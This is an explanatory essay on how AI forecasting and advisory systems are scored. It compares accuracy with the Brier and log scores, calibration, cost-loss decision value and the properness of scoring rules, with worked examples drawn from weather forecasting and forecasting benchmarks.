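# What accuracy-only scoring hides when judging AI forecasting and advisory systems

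## How forecasts and advice are scored

AI forecasting is the use of AI systems to estimate how likely future events are, such as a company filing for a stock-market listing by March or the price of petrol passing some level in April. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage and can give a percentage when instructed to. The essayist Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In a tournament that Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten human professionals led the ten best bots by a margin too small to tell from chance.

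A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. It shows both which outcome the forecaster favours (anything above 0.5 favours Yes) and how confident they are. The most familiar way to grade forecasts is to count how many were right. This ignores confidence, so forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark when the event happens. Other scores use the probability itself.

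Much of the public evidence on AI forecasters comes from three projects. ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025) uses a regularly renewed set of 1,000 questions with no known answer to compare models with the general public and with superforecasters, people who stood out in earlier forecasting tournaments. FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines a leaderboard of standard models with tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and compares both with human forecasts. Prophet Arena (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025) takes its questions from live prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens.

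### From a question to an outcome

A forecasting question needs a date and a rule for what will count as Yes. One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file the registration papers for a stock-market listing with the US securities regulator before 15 March 2026. The rules for such a question have to define what counts as filing and which source will be used to decide the answer. People write many of these questions, and software generates others from databases. According to the research group Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from databases such as FRED, which holds economic series.

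The next step is to supply news, because a model's training text stops at some date and the answer usually depends on what has happened since. Metaculus uses a search service that gathers and summarises recent articles. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, describes the 65 bots that Metaculus itself ran in the spring, nearly all of them built the same way around different models. A typical bot puts the question, its rules, the news summary and today's date into a prompt (the text that instructs the model) of about thirty lines. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out No and one way it could turn out Yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world mostly changes slowly. The model must end its reply with a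 percentage. The bot repeats the forecast five times and submits a combined figure.

In Yang and colleagues' Prophet Arena, a single search program collects the news for each event, adds the current market prices, and gives every model the same package, so a gap between two models reflects how they used the information and not how well they searched for it. Each model returns a probability and a short written rationale, but only the probability is scored. Commercial forecasters do far more searching of their own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design as a frontier model inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools. A score for such a system measures the model and scaffold together, so it may reveal little about the model itself.

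When the resolution date arrives, the question's administrators record 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if it is No. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament instead of resolving them, and those don't count toward anyone's score.

Researchers often avoid the slow wait for outcomes by backtesting, which means giving the system only information from before some past date and asking about events that have since happened. But information about the answers leaks into these tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the question could only have been settled if the answer was No. Search engines also leak later information. When the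 same researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the engine ranked articles on US politics highly, though that association only formed in January 2021.

This matters more for some datasets than others. Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known backtest, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary. These figures cover only one kind of leak, and I would treat any backtested score as weaker evidence than a live one. All three projects above pose their questions before anyone knows the answer.

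### Advice as a forecast

An advisory system goes through the same steps less formally. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant whether fifty minutes is enough to change planes in Frankfurt. The assistant looks up the airport and the airline, replies that it should be enough and puts the chance at 70%, and the traveller books the ticket. The exchange includes a question, evidence and a probability, and the outcome is known on the day of travel. Advice about facts follows the same steps. If an assistant is 70% confident that a lease allows subletting, it is forecasting that its answer will prove correct, and a lawyer can resolve the forecast by reading the lease.

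Advice is harder to score than forecasts in practice. If a system says there is "enough time", nobody has written down beforehand what would count as enough. Systems also often express confidence with a word like "probably", which a scorer has to turn into a number, and sometimes they decline to answer. But the person receiving the advice relies on the confidence as much as on the answer. Metaculus makes this point about its own benchmark, which it presents as a measure of how far people can trust an AI that says an event is likely or a risk is small enough to ignore.

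### One forecast, three scores

If an event is forecast to have a 70% chance of happening, the forecast *f* is 0.7. The resolution *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the side given more than 50% turned out right. For a single question it is simply right or wrong. (A forecast of exactly 50% favours neither side, and an evaluator needs some convention for it.)

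The Brier score is the average of (*f* − *o*)², the squared gap between forecast and outcome. It runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for forecasts that are always certain and wrong. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

The log score is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and ln is the natural logarithm. Its minimum is 0 and it has no upper limit. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.693.

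| Score for a forecast of 70% | The event happens | The event does not happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | correct | wrong |
| Brier score | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Log score | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 | −ln 0.3 = 1.204 |

In the right-hand column the log score uses 0.3, because a forecaster who gives 70% to Yes has given 30% to No. Over ten questions at 70%, of which seven resolve Yes, the forecaster has an accuracy of 70%, a Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of 0.611. Both penalties are well above zero even though Yes occurred as often as forecast, because part of any score comes from the uncertainty of the events themselves.

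The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting its true belief.

The sign of these scores causes much confusion. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards to maximise, so the log score for the successful 70% forecast is −0.357 and a higher score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that both conventions are used and that most recent work treats scores as penalties. From here on, a lower Brier or log score is better.

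Higher is better on two measures built from these scores. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as one minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. A Brier score of 0.09 becomes 70%, and someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a Brier Index of 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Metaculus compares two forecasters on the same question with a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. If a bot gives an event a 70% chance, a human professional gives it 80% and the event happens, the bot's score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If the event does not happen, the bot's score is 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41.

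### Base rate, calibration and separation

The base rate is the share of similar questions that resolve Yes. If a town gets rain on 27 days of a 90-day season, its base rate for rain is 30%. The base rate for Yes/No questions in Metaculus's spring tournament was about a third.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Separation is how far a forecaster's probabilities sort the events that happen from those that do not. (Many statisticians call this "resolution", a word that here keeps its other meaning, the recorded outcome of a question.)

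A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 27 of 90 days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 70% on 30 of the mornings, and it rains on 21 of those days. On the other 60 mornings the forecast is 10%, and it rains on 6 of those days. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and also separates the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.13 for the second.

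The US National Weather Service has included a chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that human forecasters could give such probabilities reliably.

### Where the scores came from

The Brier score came from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade a forecast. He was interested in the complaint that a grading scheme can change the forecast, because a forecaster who knows the formula may write down whatever scores well instead of what the weather map suggests. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "playing the system" and proposed his squared-error score to remove the temptation.

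Brier tried his formula on ten forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The formula adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the score that most people now use for yes/no questions. In today's form, the ten forecasts scored 0.095. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and saying 20% every time, which Brier supposed might be the long-run climate average, would have scored 0.22. He also grouped a longer series of 85 forecasts into five bands by stated probability and compared each band with how often it rained. He found that the stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, but that the forecasters needed to adjust their scale. This comparison is an early version of the calibration check that evaluators now run on language models.

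The statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score two years later. Accounts differ on where the general idea of a proper score began. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to Good's 1952 paper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy as the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956.

Both scores are still in use, and the choice between them depends partly on the evaluator's community. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, grades people with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score. For AI systems, ForecastBench and Prophet Arena use the Brier score, and FutureEval uses the log score.

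## What the share of correct answers leaves out

Accuracy doesn't account for confidence, so forecasters of very different quality can have the same accuracy. Even a forecaster with no skill can have high accuracy.

### Four forecasters who are all 80% accurate

Suppose an evaluator has 100 resolved Yes/No questions. Fifty had a 90% true probability of resolving Yes, and 45 of them did. The other fifty had a 70% true probability of resolving Yes, and 35 of them did. Nobody knows the true probability of a real event, so this example is invented, and its outcomes match the probabilities exactly to remove the effect of luck.

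Four forecasters answer all 100 questions. A gives each question its true probability, which is either 90% or 70%. B gives every question 80%, C gives every question 99% and D gives every question 51%. All four favour Yes on every question, and 80 questions resolve Yes, so each has an accuracy of 80%.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
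| A | 90% on fifty questions, 70% on fifty | 80% | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| B | always 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| C | always 99% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| D | always 51% | 80% | 0.244 | 0.681 |

A's Brier score comes entirely from the uncertainty of the events. A forecaster who always gives the true probability scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on average on the 90% questions and 0.21 on the 70% questions, which averages to 0.15. Any other forecaster's expected score is 0.15 plus the average squared gap between their forecasts and the true probabilities.

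B is 10 points off on every question, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its average squared error. B is well calibrated but lacks separation, so someone relying on it can't tell that half of the questions are three times as likely to resolve No as the other half.

C's forecasts are 9 percentage points too high on the 90% questions and 29 points too high on the 70% questions, which adds 0.046 to its average squared error. Anyone who believed C would expect one wrong answer in the hundred questions but get twenty.

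D has the opposite fault. The gaps are 39 and 19 points, which add 0.094 and leave D barely better than someone who always says 50%. D picked the right side as often as A did, but anyone who believed D would treat every question as a coin toss. (The log score puts C last instead of D, because it punishes near-certain misses much more heavily.)

Yang and colleagues make the same point with an event that has a 60% chance of happening. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both pick Yes, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Any forecast above 50% gets the same accuracy score, so accuracy scoring also gives a forecaster no reason to report its true belief.

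*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) collected forecasts of football matches from seven model versions. Each forecast included probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and a separate rating of the model's overall confidence. The study then grouped the forecasts by how confident each model was relative to its usual level. The model's top pick was right 49.8% of the time in the least confident group and 73.1% in the most confident group. A single accuracy figure would combine these groups, so readers couldn't tell which forecasts were more reliable.

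### High accuracy with no skill

In the four-forecaster example, a program that answered Yes to everything would also be 80% accurate. In real question sets, the more common answer is usually No. Of the Yes/No questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% resolved No, so always answering No would have been 67% accurate. On Metaculus's main site, about 70% resolve No. A bot that scored 70% in the tournament would sound respectable but would be only three percentage points better than a program that always answered No.

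Meteorologists had this argument in 1884. John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in 18 districts of the United States. He was right on 28 of his 100 forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 of his 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after Finley published these results, G. K. Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair* that Gilbert added that such forecasts would not require "any study of the meteorological record".

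Yet Finley did have skill. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculated that someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would have got about two of them right. Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, but his accuracy is still lower than that of someone who never forecast a tornado.

Language models can reach this sort of accuracy too. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested sixteen small open models on questions from Metaculus. GPT-2 XL, whose training data ended in 2017, had the highest accuracy on the Yes/No questions, at 71%. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was right on 68% of 145 questions, but its F1 score, which is 0 for a model that never correctly answers Yes and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.08, so all but about two of its 99 correct answers must have been No. Modern systems are far stronger, but their accuracy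 also means little unless the evaluator reports the score for always choosing the more common answer.

### Forecasts that people act on

The value of Finley's forecasts is a separate question from their skill. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a general ended them in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would do more harm than the tornado itself. The philosopher Charles Peirce had already responded to Finley with a formula for the average profit from a forecast. Murphy thinks this may be the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth.

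The modern version starts with the cost of taking precautions and the loss they would prevent. Suppose a boatyard loses $100,000 whenever a storm hits while its boats are in the water. Hauling them out beforehand costs $15,000 and prevents the whole loss. Storms come on 10 of every 100 days.

The owner can subscribe to one of two forecasting systems. System E gives a 40% chance of a storm on 20 of the 100 days, and storms come on 8 of them. On the other 80 days E gives 2.5%, and storms come on 2 of them. System F gives 10% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. Neither gives a chance above 50%, so both count as forecasting "no storm" every day and are 90% accurate.

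If the chance of a storm is *p*, leaving the boats out costs *p* × 100,000 dollars on average, and hauling them out costs 15,000 dollars. Hauling them out is therefore cheaper when *p* is above 15,000 / 100,000, or 15%. In general, protection is worth buying when the probability of the loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the same derivation for customers of the European weather centre ECMWF, and add that the loss can include human suffering if someone can put a number on it.

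An owner who follows E hauls the boats out on the 20 days with a 40% forecast, which costs $300,000. Two storms arrive on other days and cost $200,000, for a total of $500,000. An owner who follows F never sees a probability above 15%, so never protects the boats and loses $1,000,000 to ten storms. Hauling the boats out every day would cost $1,500,000.

E is worth more than F only because it reports a probability. If E reported only the outcome it judged more likely, it would forecast "no storm" on all 100 days and the owner would again lose 1,000,000 dollars. Counting each day the owner protects the boats as a storm forecast gives 12 false alarms and 2 missed storms. Accuracy is then 86%, below the 90% for never protecting them, even though protecting them on those days cuts the owner's bill in half.

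The size of the gap between E and F depends on how expensive protection is:

| Cost of protection | Protect when the chance exceeds | Total cost with E | Total cost with F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 dollars | 1% | 100,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |
| 5,000 dollars | 5% | 300,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| 15,000 dollars | 15% | 500,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |
| 50,000 dollars | 50% | 1,000,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

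When protection is very cheap, the owner uses it every day with either system. When protection costs half the loss, the owner never uses it. E is better for anyone whose protection costs between 2.5% and 40% of the loss.

In the last row, protection costs 50,000 dollars, so hauling the boats out needlessly wastes 50,000, and failing to haul them out before a storm costs 50,000 more than protecting them would have. The two mistakes are equally bad, and accuracy treats them that way. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy measures decision quality for users in exactly this position. At the boatyard's real price, a false alarm wastes 15,000 dollars and a missed storm costs an extra 85,000. The Brier score does distinguish the two systems, at 0.068 for E and 0.090 for F, because it is in effect an average over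 users with every possible ratio of cost to loss.

The same rule settles the argument about Finley. Someone who follows his forecasts pays for protection 100 times and suffers 23 unprotected tornadoes, while someone who never protects suffers 51. Following the forecasts is the better policy if protection costs between about 1% and 28% of the loss. In this simple model, plenty of people would have gained from Finley's forecasts, though Stephenson warns that skill doesn't guarantee value to any user.

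*GenCast* (2023), which describes Google DeepMind's AI weather model, uses the cost-loss rule to measure the value of its forecasts to users with different ratios of protection cost to potential loss. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasts of unusually high or low values of weather variables such as temperature. It compares a single yes/no forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together give a probability. One day ahead, the yes/no forecast had some value to users whose protection costs between about 6% and 56% of their loss, while the ensemble had some value between 1% and 89%. Users who would act on a small chance of disaster gain most from having a probability, and they often have the most at stake.

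A yes/no forecast can still be the better choice for some people. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares a single detailed forecast with an ensemble of 14 coarser ones that needed about the same computing power. At one day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, but not to those whose possible loss was two to five times the cost of protecting against it. From three days ahead, the ensemble was worth more to all users.

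The probability also has to be right. Suppose E exaggerated the chance of a storm on quiet days, giving 20% instead of 2.5%. It would still never put the chance above 50%, so its accuracy would remain 90%. But the owner would haul the boats out every day and spend $1,500,000. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives this need for reliable probabilities as its reason for reporting calibration as well as a Brier-based score.

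The system with the best score on a good general-purpose measure may not be the best for every decision. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared an AI weather model with ECMWF's conventional one on simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power. Their temperature forecasts had similar standard scores. For protecting crops from frost, the AI model predicted costs better for crops that can survive very low temperatures, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive crops. For wind power a day ahead, it scored slightly worse on a standard measure but led to slightly lower costs. Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost formulas, so the size of these differences may not carry over to real farms and grids. But an evaluator who knows what decision a system will support should probably calculate the cost of that decision directly.

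### What accuracy is good for

An accuracy of 80 correct answers out of 100 needs no explanation, but a Brier score of 0.160 means nothing to most people until they have seen a few others. Accuracy is also the correct measure when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as in a quiz.

Accuracy also works when answers come without a confidence. *WorldReasoner* (2026) includes questions that ask for a date or a quantity, and it computes no Brier or log score for those, which leaves only accuracy. An evaluator has the same problem with an older product that answers only Yes or No, though it is usually possible, and better, to ask the system for a probability.

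Accuracy may be most useful for catching errors in the evaluation itself. When Yuan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Yes/No questions, it scored 8%, far worse than a coin flip. They checked its output and found that it often wrote long strings of zeros instead of an answer.

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked models for a Yes or No and a confidence between 0 and 1. On 25 questions about geopolitics, GPT-4.1 was 88% accurate with a Brier score of 0.40, and GPT-5 was 84% accurate with a Brier score of 0.14. The two GPT-4.1 figures can't both come from the same probabilities, so they don't show that the model is usually right but badly overconfident, as they appear to. A forecaster who is right on 22 of 25 questions has a squared error of at most 0.25 on each of those 22, which happens when the right side gets barely more than 50%, and at most 1 on each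 of the 3 misses. The Brier score is the average of these errors, so it can't exceed 0.34.

The models and the scoring formula probably used the confidence number differently. The formula takes the probability of Yes as its input. A model that answers "No" with a confidence of 0.85 probably means that No is 85% likely, and if the formula treats this as an 85% chance of Yes, a good forecast gets a terrible score. The paper's examples include one correct No with a confidence of 0.85 and another with 0.34, so the number may not have meant the same thing each time. A reader could not have noticed this problem without the accuracy column.

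Paleka and colleagues similarly accept accuracy as a sanity check but "never as a primary metric on binary questions", partly because it doesn't measure skill on events that are very likely or very unlikely. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

Researchers elsewhere in machine learning rely much more on accuracy. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no classifiers, with a share above 50%. Proper scores were rare.

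Recent papers on AI forecasting mostly still report accuracy, alongside other measures. *WorldReasoner* also reports the Brier and log scores wherever a question allows them, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) reports a Brier score for questions with several possible outcomes. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) adds the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When scoring accuracy, *WorldReasoner* counts a forecast of exactly 50% as Yes, while *Forecast-Dojo* divides the mark equally among tied outcomes, so a system that gives equal chances to four outcomes earns a quarter of a mark.

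*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) reports those same measures and a "confidence gap", the average confidence on right answers minus the average confidence on wrong ones. The gap is 6 points for A, who averages 81% when right and 75% when wrong, and zero for B, C and D, who each use one confidence level for every question. The gap therefore distinguishes A from the others, which accuracy cannot do, but an evaluator would still need the Brier score or a calibration check to see that B's 80% is much safer to rely on than C's 99%.

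## Choosing between the Brier, log and other scores

The score an evaluator chooses to replace accuracy as the main measure can change which forecaster ranks higher. Of the four forecasters who were all 80% accurate, C (always 99%) beat D (always 51%) on the Brier score but lost to D on the log score. Both scores are strictly proper, so propriety is no basis for choosing between them. It does rule out some other measures, including a few that look sensible and one that a leading benchmark presented as strictly proper in 2026.

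### Why honesty pays

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* and reports a probability *r*, which may differ from *p*. The event happens with probability *p*, and the squared error is then (1 − *r*)². Otherwise the squared error is *r*². The expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster cannot control *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other part, (*r* − *p*)², is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty.

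The expected log score is −*p* ln *r* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope in *r* is (*r* − *p*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)), which is negative when *r* is below *p* and positive when *r* is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest when *r* = *p*. A dishonest report adds an expected penalty of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Here are the expected scores of a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely. Absolute error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, without squaring.

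| Report | Accuracy | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 70% | 0.246 | 0.685 | 0.496 |
| 60% | 70% | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.460 |
| 70% (honest) | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.300 | infinite | 0.300 |

Expected accuracy is the same for every report above 50%. No report does better than the honest one, so accuracy is a proper score. It isn't strictly proper, because many other reports do equally well.

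Absolute error is worse, because it rewards exaggeration. Its expected value, *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), is a straight line in *r*. The line slopes down when *p* is above 50%, so the best report is 100%, and up when *p* is below 50%, so the best report is 0%. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, found that raising the gap between forecast and outcome to a power gives a proper score only when the power is 2. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting about 84%. With an exponent of 3, the best report is about 60%.

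Propriety matters even if a language model isn't trying to maximise its score. Developers use scores to choose between models, prompts and ways of combining forecasts, so a score that favours exaggeration will lead them to choose systems that exaggerate.

### The Brier Index and its correction

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, made the Brier Index the benchmark's main measure in March 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The index is one minus the square root of the Brier score, and the institute hoped it would be easier to interpret. At the time, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best language models had 0.103, and few people can say whether that gap is large. On the index, the figures are 70.6% and 67.9%. Someone who forecast 70.6% for every event that happened and 29.4% for every event that didn't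 would get an index of 70.6%.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index must be strictly proper because it always improves when the Brier score does. A reader questioned this in the comments. Rescaling a proper score or adding a constant keeps it proper, but a nonlinear change such as a square root may not. On a single question, the square root undoes the squaring, so the index is one minus the absolute error. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely then expects an index of 58% from honestly reporting 70%, and 70% from reporting 100%.

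The institute withdrew the claim in an addendum on 5 March 2026 and thanked two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti. It also explained why the problem is small. The incentive to exaggerate comes from chance variation in the average Brier score, which shrinks as the number of independent questions grows. With ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance of Yes, the best forecast to report is about 72%. With a hundred, it is about 70.2%. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions, though not all of them are independent.

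The leaderboard's order didn't change either, because the institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root. Had it computed the index for each question and then averaged, it would have been ranking models by absolute error, and the order could have been different. The switch did change the institute's estimate of when the best models would match superforecasters, which it made by fitting a straight line to the models' progress. The estimate was March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index, because progress that is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

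Other measures built from proper scores have the same flaw. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which measures how far a forecast improves on a reference such as the long-run average. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the score inside them is proper, though the benefit of misreporting on the Brier version fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) points out that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, although the site bases its grades on the Brier score. An evaluator therefore has to check the final number that decides the ranking, after all the averaging and rescaling, as well as the formula for one question.

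### Every proper score is an average over decisions

In the boatyard example, where the owner acts on any chance of a storm above 15%, a false alarm costs 0.15 of the possible loss and a missed storm costs an extra 0.85. For any user with a decision threshold *c*, a false alarm counts as *c* and a miss as 1 − *c* on the same scale.

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a way to compare forecasters that covers every proper score and every simple two-way decision. As Buja and colleagues explain, every proper score is a weighted average of the losses that users with different decision thresholds would suffer if they followed the forecasts. Proper scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold.

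If a forecast gives a 70% chance to an event that happens, users with thresholds below 70% act and lose nothing. Users with a threshold *c* above 70% do not act, and each loses 1 − *c*, which is 0.2 at a threshold of 80% and 0.1 at 90%. Averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the loss is the area of a triangle 0.3 wide and 0.3 high, or 0.045. Doubling this gives the Brier score, 0.09.

If each threshold is instead weighted by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), the loss at each threshold above 70% becomes (1 − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *c*)) = 1/*c*. Integrating this from 0.7 to 1 gives −ln 0.7 = 0.357, which is the log score.

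The Brier score's weight is 2 at every threshold. The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and rises to about 8 at 15%, 101 at 1% and 1,001 at 0.1%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that rankings on the two scores can differ because of these different weights. Accuracy puts all its weight on the 50% threshold.

The weights also determine how strongly a score discourages small errors. For a report close to the true belief, the extra expected penalty is about half the weight at that belief times the squared gap between the two. The log score penalises a one-point error twice as much as the Brier score at a belief of 50%, and about 25 times as much at 2%.

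### Why C and D swap places

Users with thresholds below 51% act on both C's and D's forecasts, and users with thresholds above 99% act on neither, so C and D lead to different decisions only at thresholds in between. At those thresholds, a user who follows C acts on all hundred questions and has 20 false alarms, while a user who follows D never acts and misses 80 events.

At a threshold of 60%, C's false alarms give a loss of 20 × 0.6 = 12 and D's misses give a loss of 80 × 0.4 = 32, so C is far better. At a threshold of 90%, the losses are 18 for C and 8 for D. The losses are equal at 80%, the frequency of the events.

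| Decision thresholds | Better forecaster | Lead on the Brier score | Lead on the log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% to 80% | C | 0.084 | 0.181 |
| 80% to 99% | D | 0.036 | 0.429 |
| All thresholds | depends on the score | C by 0.048 | D by 0.248 |

C has the better Brier score because it is the better guide over a wider range of thresholds and by larger margins. D wins on the log score because it is the better guide for users who need to be nearly certain before they act. About two thirds of its 0.429 lead comes from thresholds between 95% and 99%.

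The Brier score penalises overconfidence and hedging equally when they miss the true probability by the same distance, but the log score penalises overconfidence more. For an event with an 80% chance, reports of 70% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.17, while their expected log scores are 0.526 and 0.545 (lower is better). *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) summarises this as the log score rewarding caution.

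People disagree about how harshly a score should penalize a forecaster who gives a tiny probability to an event that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the log score makes it an "unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. He thought small differences between small probabilities should not matter so much. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the opposite objection, that the Brier score is too lenient on these forecasters. Neither objection holds for every use. Selten's is reasonable when nobody would act differently on a 0.1% chance than on a 1% chance, but not when someone is deciding whether to build a flood wall, because that difference can change the decision.

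In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues avoid choosing a single score by plotting the average penalty at every decision threshold, a graph they call a Murphy curve. With the usual scaling, the curve's height at 50% is the share of wrong answers and the area beneath it is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster does better on every proper score and gives every user better guidance, so the choice of score can affect their ranking only when the curves cross.

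They applied this to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The US agency NOAA had a lower curve than the Korean Space Weather Agency throughout, so no choice of score could have reversed their order. But the order of the Korean agency and Trinity College Dublin depended on the score. The Korean forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.193, but their log score was infinite, against 0.587 for Dublin, because at least once the agency gave zero probability to an outcome that happened.

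The Brier and log scores often disagree only slightly about strong forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared six versions of one language model on 965 questions. The two scores ranked the versions in the same order except for the top two, whose Brier scores were 0.1648 and 0.1653. An evaluator who finds a much larger disagreement should look for a few near-certain forecasts that turned out wrong.

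### Beta and spherical scores

An evaluator can design a score by choosing how much weight to put on each threshold. Buja and colleagues introduced a family of scores that give threshold *c* a weight of *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(β−1), where the evaluator picks α and β. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. As both grow equally large, the weight concentrates around the 50% threshold and the score approaches accuracy.

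The weights centre on α/(α + β), so changing the ratio of α to β shifts the emphasis towards higher or lower probabilities. For the boatyard's threshold of 15%, an evaluator could choose α = 3 and β = 17. The average threshold is then 15%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, so the score mostly measures how well the forecasts would serve owners with similar costs. Turtel and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 8 to emphasise low probabilities, and α = β = 8 to emphasise the region around 50%.

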